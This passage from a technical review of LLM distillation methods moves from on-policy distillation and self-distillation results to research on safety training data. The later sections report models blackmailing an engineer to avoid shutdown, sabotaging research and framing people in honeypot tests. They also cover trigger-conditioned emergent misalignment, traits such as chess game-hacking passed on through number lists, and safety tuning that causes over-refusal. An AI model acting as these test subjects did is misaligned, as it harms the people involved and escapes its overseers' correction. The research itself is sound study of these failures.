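Either change alone recovered 3 or 4 points, and the two together recovered nearly 17. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which each unfamiliar token does harm independently of the others. Response length may explain part of the result. TESSY's responses were about 7,600 tokens shorter than the teacher's, and the tests cut the student off at 40,000 tokens, so a student that had learned to write responses as long as GPT-OSS's could reach the limit before finishing. But the version with alternating thinking and a teacher-written answer should have had the same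 short thinking, and it scored only 11.85.

The training was also harsh, with runs of up to nine epochs at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which had caused severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' tests. Gentler training might have reduced the damage from the teacher's responses. But TESSY needed long training, because the student got worse at first and only returned to its starting level in the third epoch. A developer who stopped early would have concluded that the method had failed.

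TESSY's advantage over teacher-only data was smaller when the teacher was more similar to the student. It was 16.79 points with GPT-OSS, 3.45 with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.07 with Qwen3-235B, which belongs to the student's own family. The advantage was also small for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a less thoroughly trained reasoning model, whose OJBench score rose from 5.82 to 11.42 with GPT-OSS's responses alone and to 12.50 with TESSY. These results support alternating between two models mainly when a heavily trained student learns from a very different teacher.

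Huang and colleagues tried some cheaper fixes too. Asking the teacher to imitate the student's style didn't prevent the damage. Attaching a separate system prompt to the teacher's data, in training and in testing, brought the OJBench score back to about 14. (The paper's text appears to swap the gains for two benchmarks, and this figure follows its table.)

### Practising on its own mistakes

TESSY's data are still fixed text in which a strong model solved the problems, so they contain few of the mistakes the student would make. Training on a teacher's text gives the student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, a weakness researchers call exposure bias.

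Suppose the student makes a mistake once in every 100 reasoning steps and the teacher once in every 10,000. In 200-step solutions, 87% of the student's attempts will contain at least one mistake, compared with 2% of the teacher's. A student trained on the teacher's solutions therefore sees almost no examples of how to continue after a mistake, although it will need to do so in most of its own attempts.

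The remedy has its roots in robotics. In DAgger, a method that Ross and colleagues published around 2010, the learner acts and an expert labels the situations the learner actually reaches. Agarwal and colleagues and Gu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in 2023. It is now called on-policy distillation, and each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and have the current student answer them.
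2. Run the teacher once over each answer and record the probability it gives to every token the student wrote.
3. Score each token by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. Raise the probability of tokens with positive scores and lower that of tokens with negative scores.
5. Discard the answers and sample new ones from the updated student.

With $p_\theta$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, the loss is

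$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

This is the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, summed over the tokens in text that the student wrote. In the usual implementation, the update for each token uses only that token's score and ignores the token's effect on later ones.

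The three-token example from earlier shows how this differs from SFT on the teacher's text:

| | "The" | "It" | "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Score when the student writes it | −1.95 | −0.22 | +2.64 |
| Average push, on-policy distillation | −0.46 | +0.27 | +0.20 |
| Average push, SFT on the teacher's text | −0.60 | −0.05 | +0.65 |

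Both methods lower the probability of "The". SFT moves nearly all of that probability to "Certainly", the token the teacher rates most likely. On-policy distillation at first raises "It" more, because the student already writes "It" fairly often and the teacher gives it a reasonable probability. On-policy distillation therefore preserves more of the student's existing habits, but the student is slower to learn an important token that it rarely writes.

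Thinking Machines illustrates the scores with a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but Qwen3-4B treated the question as arithmetic. Its teacher, Qwen3-235B, gave the worst scores to tokens that began misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning with only a right-or-wrong mark would have penalised the whole response without locating the error.

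The method needs the teacher's probability for each token, which many commercial providers don't supply. It is also harder to use when the two models divide text into tokens differently. TESSY avoids both problems because the models exchange only text.

### What on-policy distillation costs

The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in its 2025 report on Qwen3, starting both from a model that had already been through SFT on a teacher's responses. Thinking Machines quotes these results:

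| Further training | GPU hours | Graduate-level science | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 61.3 | 67.6 |

On-policy distillation did better at a tenth of the cost, provided that a suitable teacher already exists.

Thinking Machines then tried to reproduce the result. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher-written responses, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The company extrapolates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that basis, on-policy distillation took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute, depending on whether the teacher-written dataset already existed. The extrapolation assumes that SFT would have kept improving at the same rate, so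 the compute comparison is less certain than the measured score.

An older version of the student can also serve as the teacher. In Thinking Machines' experiment with company documents and chat data, SFT raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then had the fine-tuned model answer general chat prompts while the original Qwen3-8B scored the answers. IFEval recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%. The second stage used no company documents, so the extra gain probably came from the model answering questions better in general.

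### A student that learns from a demonstration

On-policy distillation normally requires a second model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, removed that requirement in January with Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning. The developer gives one copy of the model the prompt together with an expert's worked response, and that copy acts as the teacher. The student receives only the prompt. With $c$ for the demonstration, the loss is

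$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c)\bigr)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is a slow-moving average of the student's weights. The student writes the responses, and the teacher scores them with the demonstration in view. The expert can be a stronger model, so this is a way to use a stronger model's text without training the student to reproduce it. In practice Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from the forward KL at each token, though the student still wrote the text.

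The method works only if a demonstration makes the model a better teacher without changing how it writes too much. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires choosing the right software tool and calling it correctly. The model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. They also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests that the teacher wasn't just copying the correct call from the demonstration. The teacher's distribution was 0.68 nats from the original model's, while ordinary SFT on the same demonstrations moved the model 1.26 nats. The teacher was therefore closer to the original model than the SFT model was, although the 0.68 doesn't measure how far the student had moved by the end of training.

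Self-distillation reached higher accuracy than SFT on tool use, chemistry and medical questions. It was also the only method tested that taught each skill without significantly lowering the model's average score on six older benchmarks. When the researchers used it to train one model on the three skills in turn, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, while the model trained with SFT lost earlier ones.

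The method also taught new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen, and asked direct questions about them. They also asked indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year:

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
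| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

The scores on indirect questions are the more interesting ones, because a model that had only memorised answers would do badly on them.

How well self-distillation works depends heavily on model size, because a small model makes poor use of a demonstration. On the chemistry questions, it beat SFT by 7 points with a 14B model and by 4 with a 7B model, but did worse than SFT with a 3B model. It also takes about 2.5 times the compute of SFT and four times as long. It can also cause its own pattern overfitting. The teacher sometimes opens with "Based on the text...", and the student learns to write this even when it has no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

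### Feedback in place of a demonstration

The extra information can also be a report of what went wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write programs and ran tests on them. They gave a copy of the model the error message and, if another of the student's attempts had passed, that correct solution. The copy then rescored the original program token by token. In one illustration, the program returns the numbers from 1 to n and the feedback is "Don't include n". The copy gives low scores to the few characters that set the end of the range.

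Hübotter and colleagues also tested whether the student really has to write the training text. They had the same informed copy write solutions, kept the successful ones, and used them for ordinary SFT:

| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFEval | Creative writing | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 13.7 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the informed copy's solutions | 42.7 | 83.7 | 8.9 | 41.4 |
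| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 10.8 | 41.8 |
| Self-distillation from feedback | 48.8 | 83.2 | 11.1 | 42.4 |

Training on the fixed data produced about 70% of the improvement in programming, slightly more than GRPO did. The average on other tests was one point lower than with self-distillation, mostly because of creative writing, though IFEval was half a point higher. Training on the student's own outputs therefore helped clearly with the new skill but only a little with the old ones. Self-distillation could have had an unfair advantage because its teacher improves during training, but a separate comparison with the teacher frozen at its initial weights still gave 48.8%. In a similar test on tool use by Shenfeld and colleagues, training on fixed responses from a teacher that had been shown demonstrations worked better than SFT on the demonstrations but worse than the on-policy version.

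### Teachers the student can't learn from

By mid-2026, several groups had found strong teachers that did not improve their students. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes a 1.5B reasoning student with two possible teachers: a 7B model from the same training pipeline, and a copy of the student that had been through more reinforcement learning. The 7B model was slightly better at maths, but the student gained nothing from it. Learning from the copy closed more than 80% of the gap between the student and the copy.

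In the same paper's next experiment, the improved 1.5B model was the student and the 7B model was the teacher. Although the teacher scored slightly higher than the student, the student lost its gains from reinforcement learning during training. On-policy distillation moves a student towards the teacher's usual way of reasoning, whether or not that is better than what the student already does.

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4B model trained with GRPO, produced the worst student, whose accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2%. The best teacher was a 1.7B model trained in the same way. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* reported good results with a 4B GRPO teacher and the same student. The two findings may still be compatible, because the teacher in that paper was trained with GRPO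 directly from a base model and so probably still wrote much like one. Wang and colleagues' teacher appears to have started from the fully post-trained Qwen3-4B.

They attribute the failure to the teacher's scores, which, averaged over a response, were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A developer could check for this before training by sampling answers to problems with known solutions, but the check isn't reliable. The best teacher in the same experiment also started with higher scores for wrong answers and only later recovered. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*, the 7B teacher that taught the student nothing separated right answers from wrong ones just as well as the teacher that worked.

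A short trial run gives better information. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* found that the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful runs but hardly changed in the failing run.

### Tokens the student almost never writes

Part of the problem is the loss: the less often the student writes a token, the less on-policy distillation can teach the student to write it. In the three-token example, the student writes "Certainly" 5% of the time, and the average push on it is 0.20. If the student wrote it once in 10,000 responses, the push would fall to about 0.001, while SFT on the teacher's text would still give a push of 0.70.

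In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tokens that the teacher favoured and the student neglected. The student's median probability for these tokens was about 0.0002. With four responses per prompt, 95.5% of them had less than a 1% chance of appearing even once. When Yu and colleagues directly raised the student's probabilities for these tokens, using the teacher's list of likely tokens at each position, average maths accuracy rose from 6.87% to 18.32%.

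*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) traced a collapse in training to a single token, the one that ends a response. Qwen3-1.7B-Base uses a different end marker from its teacher, Qwen3-8B. Training made the student's own marker less likely, because the teacher gave it almost no probability, but couldn't make the teacher's marker more likely, because the student never wrote it. Without a likely way to stop, the student wrote longer responses that began to repeat themselves. Giving both models the same end marker fixed the problem, as did leaving end markers out of the loss, so it is worth checking whether the markers match before any run.

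Repetition is hard to correct with this method once it starts. When a response has already repeated a sentence many times, the teacher also assigns a high probability to repeating it again, so the repetition scores well. Yu and colleagues found one response that repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. In their tests, sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between the models by a factor of 63. The share of repetitive responses rose from 17% to 48% over training. Because the loss can fall while the student's responses get worse, developers should also track response length and the share of responses that finish.

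Zhang and colleagues address this by switching to the forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher prefers. On maths, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points over standard on-policy distillation and lengthened each step by at most 7%. Applying the forward KL everywhere was no better.

### Long responses and reasoning models

A teacher's scores are also less useful late in a long response, because by then the teacher is judging text quite unlike its own. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* tested this by letting a teacher take over from the student partway through. The teacher's continuation raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. Training worked best with responses of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens or more, training became unstable, starting at the ends of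 the responses.

Self-distillation can also make reasoning models worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of them on maths problems, using as each model's teacher a copy of itself that was shown the worked solution. All five scored lower on competition maths afterwards, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Showing the teacher the solution caused the decline. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher, its score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% if the teacher did not see the solution, but fell to 35.0% if it did.

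A teacher model that is given the solution doesn't need words like "wait" or "maybe", so it gives those tokens low scores. The student then learns to express less doubt, although it still has to find the answer without the solution. Kaur and colleagues found that their trained models were less likely to check their work or backtrack. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the models did as well as before or better, because they reached an answer sooner. They did worse with limits above 30,000 tokens, where the original models used the extra tokens to correct their mistakes. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution.

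Shenfeld and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. On medical questions whose reference answers contained no reasoning, their method raised Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT lowered it to 23.5%. But the model's answers averaged about 4,600 tokens, close to the lengths at which Kaur and colleagues also saw benefits. A 7B OLMo model was also the one that lost only 0.8 points in Kaur and colleagues' maths experiment. For a reasoning model that has to solve long problems, a stronger teacher that isn't shown the solution is the safer choice.

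### Starting with the teacher's text

On-policy distillation can't easily teach tokens the student never writes, so introducing them first by SFT helps. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned little from a 4B teacher through on-policy distillation alone. When the researchers first trained it on 200,000 of the teacher's responses, it learned faster and reached a higher final score. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the student trained without SFT never received those responses in any form.

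Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to two effects of SFT. It makes the teacher's preferred tokens probable enough for the student to sample, and it reduces the number of badly mismatched positions, which disturb learning at other positions because all tokens share the same weights. In their measurements, a full update moved a token's probability in the direction of its score only about half the time, while updating one position alone nearly always did.

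Starting with SFT doesn't guarantee a large gain from on-policy distillation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, on-policy distillation with a reasoning teacher after SFT raised average maths accuracy from 52.9% to 58.1% for an 8B student and from 47.0% to 50.8% for a 4B one, but only from 20.1% to 20.9% for a 1.7B one. These students were base models, and a student that already has good chat abilities could lose some of them during SFT, so the low learning rates that limit forgetting matter here too.

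The order makes sense if on-policy distillation mostly strengthens what the student can already do. Wang and colleagues found that it greatly improved accuracy when the student had a few attempts at each problem, but with up to 1,024 attempts, the untrained model nearly matched the trained one. Shenfeld and colleagues still saw gains at up to 128 attempts, so a demonstration may add something that an ordinary teacher's scores don't. However, 128 attempts is a weaker test than 1,024.

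### How much the student's authorship adds

These experiments often change several things at once, including the teacher, the loss and the amount of data. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (November 2026), Chang, Wu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of who writes the responses. They made a student by averaging the weights of five specialist models, each trained from the same base model for a different kind of image task, such as reading documents or solving maths problems with diagrams. This student scored 67.6 across 19 benchmarks. They then trained it briefly, using the relevant specialist as the teacher for each question. The student reached 69.8 when it wrote the responses itself and 68.6 when it trained on fixed responses from the teachers.

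The 1.2-point gap is well above the roughly 0.15 points that the researchers attribute to re-running the tests, and it is more than half of the total gain. It is still small compared with the differences in Huang and colleagues' experiments, largely because a student made by averaging its teachers already writes much like them. Chang and colleagues also cite work on text models with a shared base in which carefully tuned training on fixed teacher data matched the on-policy version.

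The way the teacher scored each token mattered about as much. In a second implementation, scoring only the token the student had written gave 68.1, while comparing the two models' full distributions gave 69.4. The single-token form of on-policy distillation takes less compute, but it did slightly worse than fixed teacher responses had in the first implementation. A developer whose teacher and student share a base model can reasonably try fixed responses first, and spend the extra compute on sampling during training if the result falls short.

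## Choosing data to train safety behaviour and values

Most of the experiments so far trained a skill, such as mathematics or programming, that a stronger model had and the student lacked. Safety training usually aims to make a model do reliably what it can already do. A model that blackmails an engineer in one test run out of five is able to refrain, but the developer wants it to refrain every time, including in situations the training data didn't cover. Plain samples of the student's own good behaviour are a weak way to teach this.

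### Good behaviour without the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which training data would stop this. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, test scenarios that offer a model a harmful way to reach its goal. The harmful options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

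The first training data came from tens of thousands of scenarios that Claude generated to closely resemble the tests. A judge model removed every transcript in which the assistant took the harmful option. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the scores of Anthropic's preference model worked even less well.

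Next, they added instructions to the system prompt while sampling the responses, then removed them before training. The best instructions were to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on this data, after the same filtering, lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant declined the harmful option in both datasets, but it explained its ethical reasons more often with the added instructions.

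The formula for rejection sampling may explain why the plain transcripts had so little effect. If the model misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios too, the filter kept 78% of its transcripts, and the data mismatch was $-\ln 0.78$, or about 0.25 nats, a very small systematic signal in a transcript of about 3,000 tokens. The added instructions also changed the transcripts that would have passed the filter anyway, so the student had much more to learn from transcripts written with those instructions. This calculation assumes that the student wrote the plain transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues call them on-policy but don't name the model that wrote them.

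### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut more capacity without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and suggests what the operators should find out before choosing one.

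Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data as well as being the model trained on it. Kutasov and colleagues preferred it to the more capable Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. The main steps were:

1. Claude reads a section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and invents a situation in which a user needs advice.
2. It drafts the user's prompt and then revises it.
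3. It answers the prompt with added instructions that encourage responses in line with the constitution.
4. Claude reviews the whole transcript beside the relevant section and rewrites the response to fit it better.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts, filtered | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts written with added instructions, about 29 million tokens | About 3% |
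| The same kind of transcripts, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, about 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without revising the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

The advice data matched a honeypot dataset 28 times its size, but only with the final rewrite. Without it, the responses still came from Claude Sonnet 4 under added instructions, but training on them was hardly better than no training. The same model did the rewriting, so a more capable writer can't explain the gain. The rewrite differed in giving the model a draft to improve and the relevant principles. The edited responses were therefore less like what the student would have written unprompted, and training on them worked far better.

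This seems to conflict with the experiments on reasoning models, in which Huang and colleagues found that responses written with access to the answer made a student worse. The difference may be in what the student has to learn. A model given the answer to a programming problem can leave out the useful part of the response, whereas a model given an ethical principle can write out how the principle applies, which is what the student needs to learn.

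Kutasov and colleagues used only the student as the editor, so their results support editing but don't show whether the student edits better than another model would. A developer whose student reasons poorly about ethics might need a stronger editor. The experiments also come from one company and used older models, with extended thinking turned off in the data.

The advice-trained model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, ahead of models trained on either size of honeypot dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can therefore produce a good result on that test without fixing most of the underlying problem.

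### Documents and stories

Developers can also teach values before a model learns to chat. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents that Claude had written about its constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave the models ordinary chat training. A large set of this material lowered the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%, though little of it resembled the test. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour.

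Models recalled the contents of the constitution more accurately and invented less when trained on documents than when trained on the same information rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model trained to answer questions about unfamiliar facts may learn that the assistant makes things up. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with unknown facts are consistent with this explanation. A sensible order is therefore to introduce new information about values in documents and then use edited conversations to teach the model to apply it.

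### Bad examples from the student and from another model

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One remedy is to reword the training prompts so that they ask for the bad behaviour for a legitimate reason. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way often behave well on ordinary questions but still behave badly when a question resembles the reworded prompts.

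In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad answers to about 5,000 security questions. The training prompts asked for examples of poor advice to show at a workshop, and either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-32B wrote the answers. The researchers then asked the tuned models eight unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, once in their ordinary form and once with a trigger that presented them as material for a security class.

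After training on Qwen's answers, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned replies to the ordinary questions. With the trigger, 11.6% of its replies were misaligned, rising to 29.8% on the worst question, which asked what it would wish for. After training on its own answers, the rate was 0% on every question, with or without the trigger.

The advantage of the student's own answers was much less consistent when the training prompts had no educational framing. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies:

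| Student and training data | Framed, tested with trigger: other model's responses | Framed, tested with trigger: own responses | Unframed, ordinary test: other model's responses | Unframed, ordinary test: own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, security advice | 11.6 | 0 | 56.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 8.0 | 0 | 57.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, repeated | 7.3 | 0.05 | 35.8 | 26.2 |
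| Qwen3-32B, security advice | 3.3 | 1.3 | 51.4 | 46.4 |

The zero-gradient result for a model's own samples explains much of this pattern. With the framing kept, GPT-4.1 trains on what it would have written itself. Without the framing, GPT-4.1 would rarely give dangerous advice in reply to a security question, so a bad answer is unlikely in that context even if GPT-4.1 wrote it. In the insecure-code experiments, the researchers sampled GPT-4.1's responses with the educational framing and then trained on them with plain prompts.

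Anthropic used the same technique for a good purpose when it sampled responses under added instructions and removed the instructions before training. In both cases, the student learned to do without instructions what it had previously done only with them. A developer who samples responses with a special prompt should therefore decide deliberately whether to keep the prompt in the training data, because keeping it mostly preserves the student's behaviour, while removing it makes the prompted behaviour more of a default.

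The 20-point gap for unframed security advice is weak evidence that a student's own bad answers do more harm. With the trigger added, the rate was lower for GPT-4.1's own answers (65.9%) than for Qwen's (67.8%). The two insecure-code experiments used the same original responses from Claude on slightly different sets of prompts, yet their rates after unframed training were 57.7% and 35.8%, a difference as large as the security-advice gap.

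Another test varied the mismatch by having five models write obviously wrong answers to the same 5,062 trivia questions, with a system prompt that presented this as a game. The researchers ranked the five answers to each question by their likelihood under the student and trained a separate copy of the student on each rank. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the student and the training prompt as the trigger, misalignment rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% with the fourth most likely, and was 7.4% with the least likely. With Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. A likelihood score can help predict this side effect, but training on the student's own answers doesn't reliably prevent it. In a direct comparison on the same task, Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate was 15.1% with its own answers and 16.1% with DeepSeek's.

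Adding good examples doesn't reliably fix the problem either, so removing bad examples is safer than diluting them. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Almost none of the tuned model's replies to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when a system prompt told it to answer inside a code template.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

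Even harmless-looking responses can change a student's values. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from a teacher's responses although the responses have nothing to do with that trait. Their best-known experiment worked as follows:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves owls. This prompted copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
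3. A filter removes any response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, trains on the numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names owls more often than before.

A control student trained on numbers from an unprompted copy doesn't change in this way. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was code or written reasoning, and for harmful traits as well as harmless preferences. The effect generally did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

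van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. The strength also varied with the trait. In the most striking case, Qwen mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies about politicians after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour him, compared with 0.06% in the control. Some preferences moved the wrong way, and Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often than the control did. The number lists gave little away: a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's did barely better than chance.

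### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument. Let the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let training change the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ describes how the model's outputs on some unrelated prompts change with its weights, the teacher's outputs on those prompts shift by about $J\Delta$. A student that takes one small gradient step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs changes its weights by

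$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student's step is never opposed to the teacher's change, and it partly follows that change whenever the teacher's outputs on the unrelated prompts have moved at all.

Suppose a model has two weights. Training moves the teacher's first weight by 1, which makes it prefer owls and also raises a number output by 1. That output depends equally on both weights, so $J = (1, 1)$. If a student starts from the teacher's original weights, training it to match the new output moves both weights by $\eta$. The student therefore acquires part of the preference for owls, even though it was trained only on numbers. In a different model, the weights that affect number outputs would have no particular connection to owls.

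The argument applies only to small changes. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that guarantees a useful direction only for the student's first step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee alignment over many steps. The argument also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher was given a system prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged.

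Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. They found that the system prompt shifts the model's internal activations mostly in one direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the data prevented nearly all of the transfer. Restoring the original activations along the student's learned direction removed more than half of the trait. The direction improves predictions of the number lists most reliably in the model it came from, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between models.

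Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of LoRA's added weights and disappeared when they trained all the original weights. The system prompt mattered too. At one size, Qwen named wolves in 50.4% of its replies when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Its rate before training was 8.9%. These findings suggest that the effect is fragile, though many developers use LoRA and keep the same system prompt in training and deployment.

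Calling this transfer only an artefact may understate the risk for ordinary instruction data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3.6 model to count letters and had it answer about 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions. They removed prompts and answers that mentioned counting or spelling, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest using ordinary SFT with LoRA. Its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they limited LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student. Training it on its own answers to the same prompts gave 26.6%. A Nemotron student gained nothing from the Qwen teacher's answers, though it learned letter counting easily when trained on it directly.

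They also transferred more worrying traits through lists of numbers. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated at chess by hacking the game. Its students tried to hack the game 58.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% before training. These two experiments trained students on the teacher's token probabilities, which contain more information than its text. The French habit also transferred through text alone, but more weakly and with 50 times as many examples.

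The risk applies to sources that otherwise look like the best match for a student, such as a fine-tuned sibling, a specialist trained from the same base, or a copy with a long system prompt. Any of these might pass on a hidden change, whereas the student itself, sampled without extra instructions, has none to pass on. A developer should therefore test the source model itself for unwanted behaviour, even if its responses all look harmless. If the tests find a problem, using a different model is safer than filtering the data by subject, which may not remove the problem. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a KL penalty during training as another defence.

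Generating the responses with a model from another family reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence of transfer between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as they usually do in instruction datasets. Hidden signals could also be useful. Anthropic's edited responses came from a prompted copy of the student, so some of their benefit may have come from hidden signals as well as from the stated reasons, but nobody has tested this.

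### Learning a safety policy from the student's own responses

Ordinary tuning on safe responses can make a model refuse too often and weaken its other abilities. Two methods from June 2026 try to avoid this with on-policy distillation, using a modified copy of the student as the teacher.

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written safety policy. A stronger model writes harmful requests that would break the policy, and the student answers them without seeing the policy. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, as in Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, but its prompt contains the policy instead of an expert's response.

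Before training, the method selects the requests on which the policy makes the most difference. The student answers each request, the teacher answers it with the policy in view, and the score is the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers under the student:

$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_{\text{student}} \mid x) - \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_{\text{teacher}} \mid x)$$

A high score means that the student assigns a high probability to its own answer and a low probability to the policy-guided one. Choosing high-scoring examples reverses the usual advice to prefer familiar responses, because training on a request teaches the student little if it already follows the policy on that request.

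Wu and colleagues compared their method with SFT on safe responses from the stronger model. General ability in the table is the average accuracy on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics:

| Student | Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered fully | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 19.3% | 92.0% | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT | 5.6% | 73.2% | 21.3 |
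| Llama-3.2-3B | PolicyAlign | 4.7% | 90.0% | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
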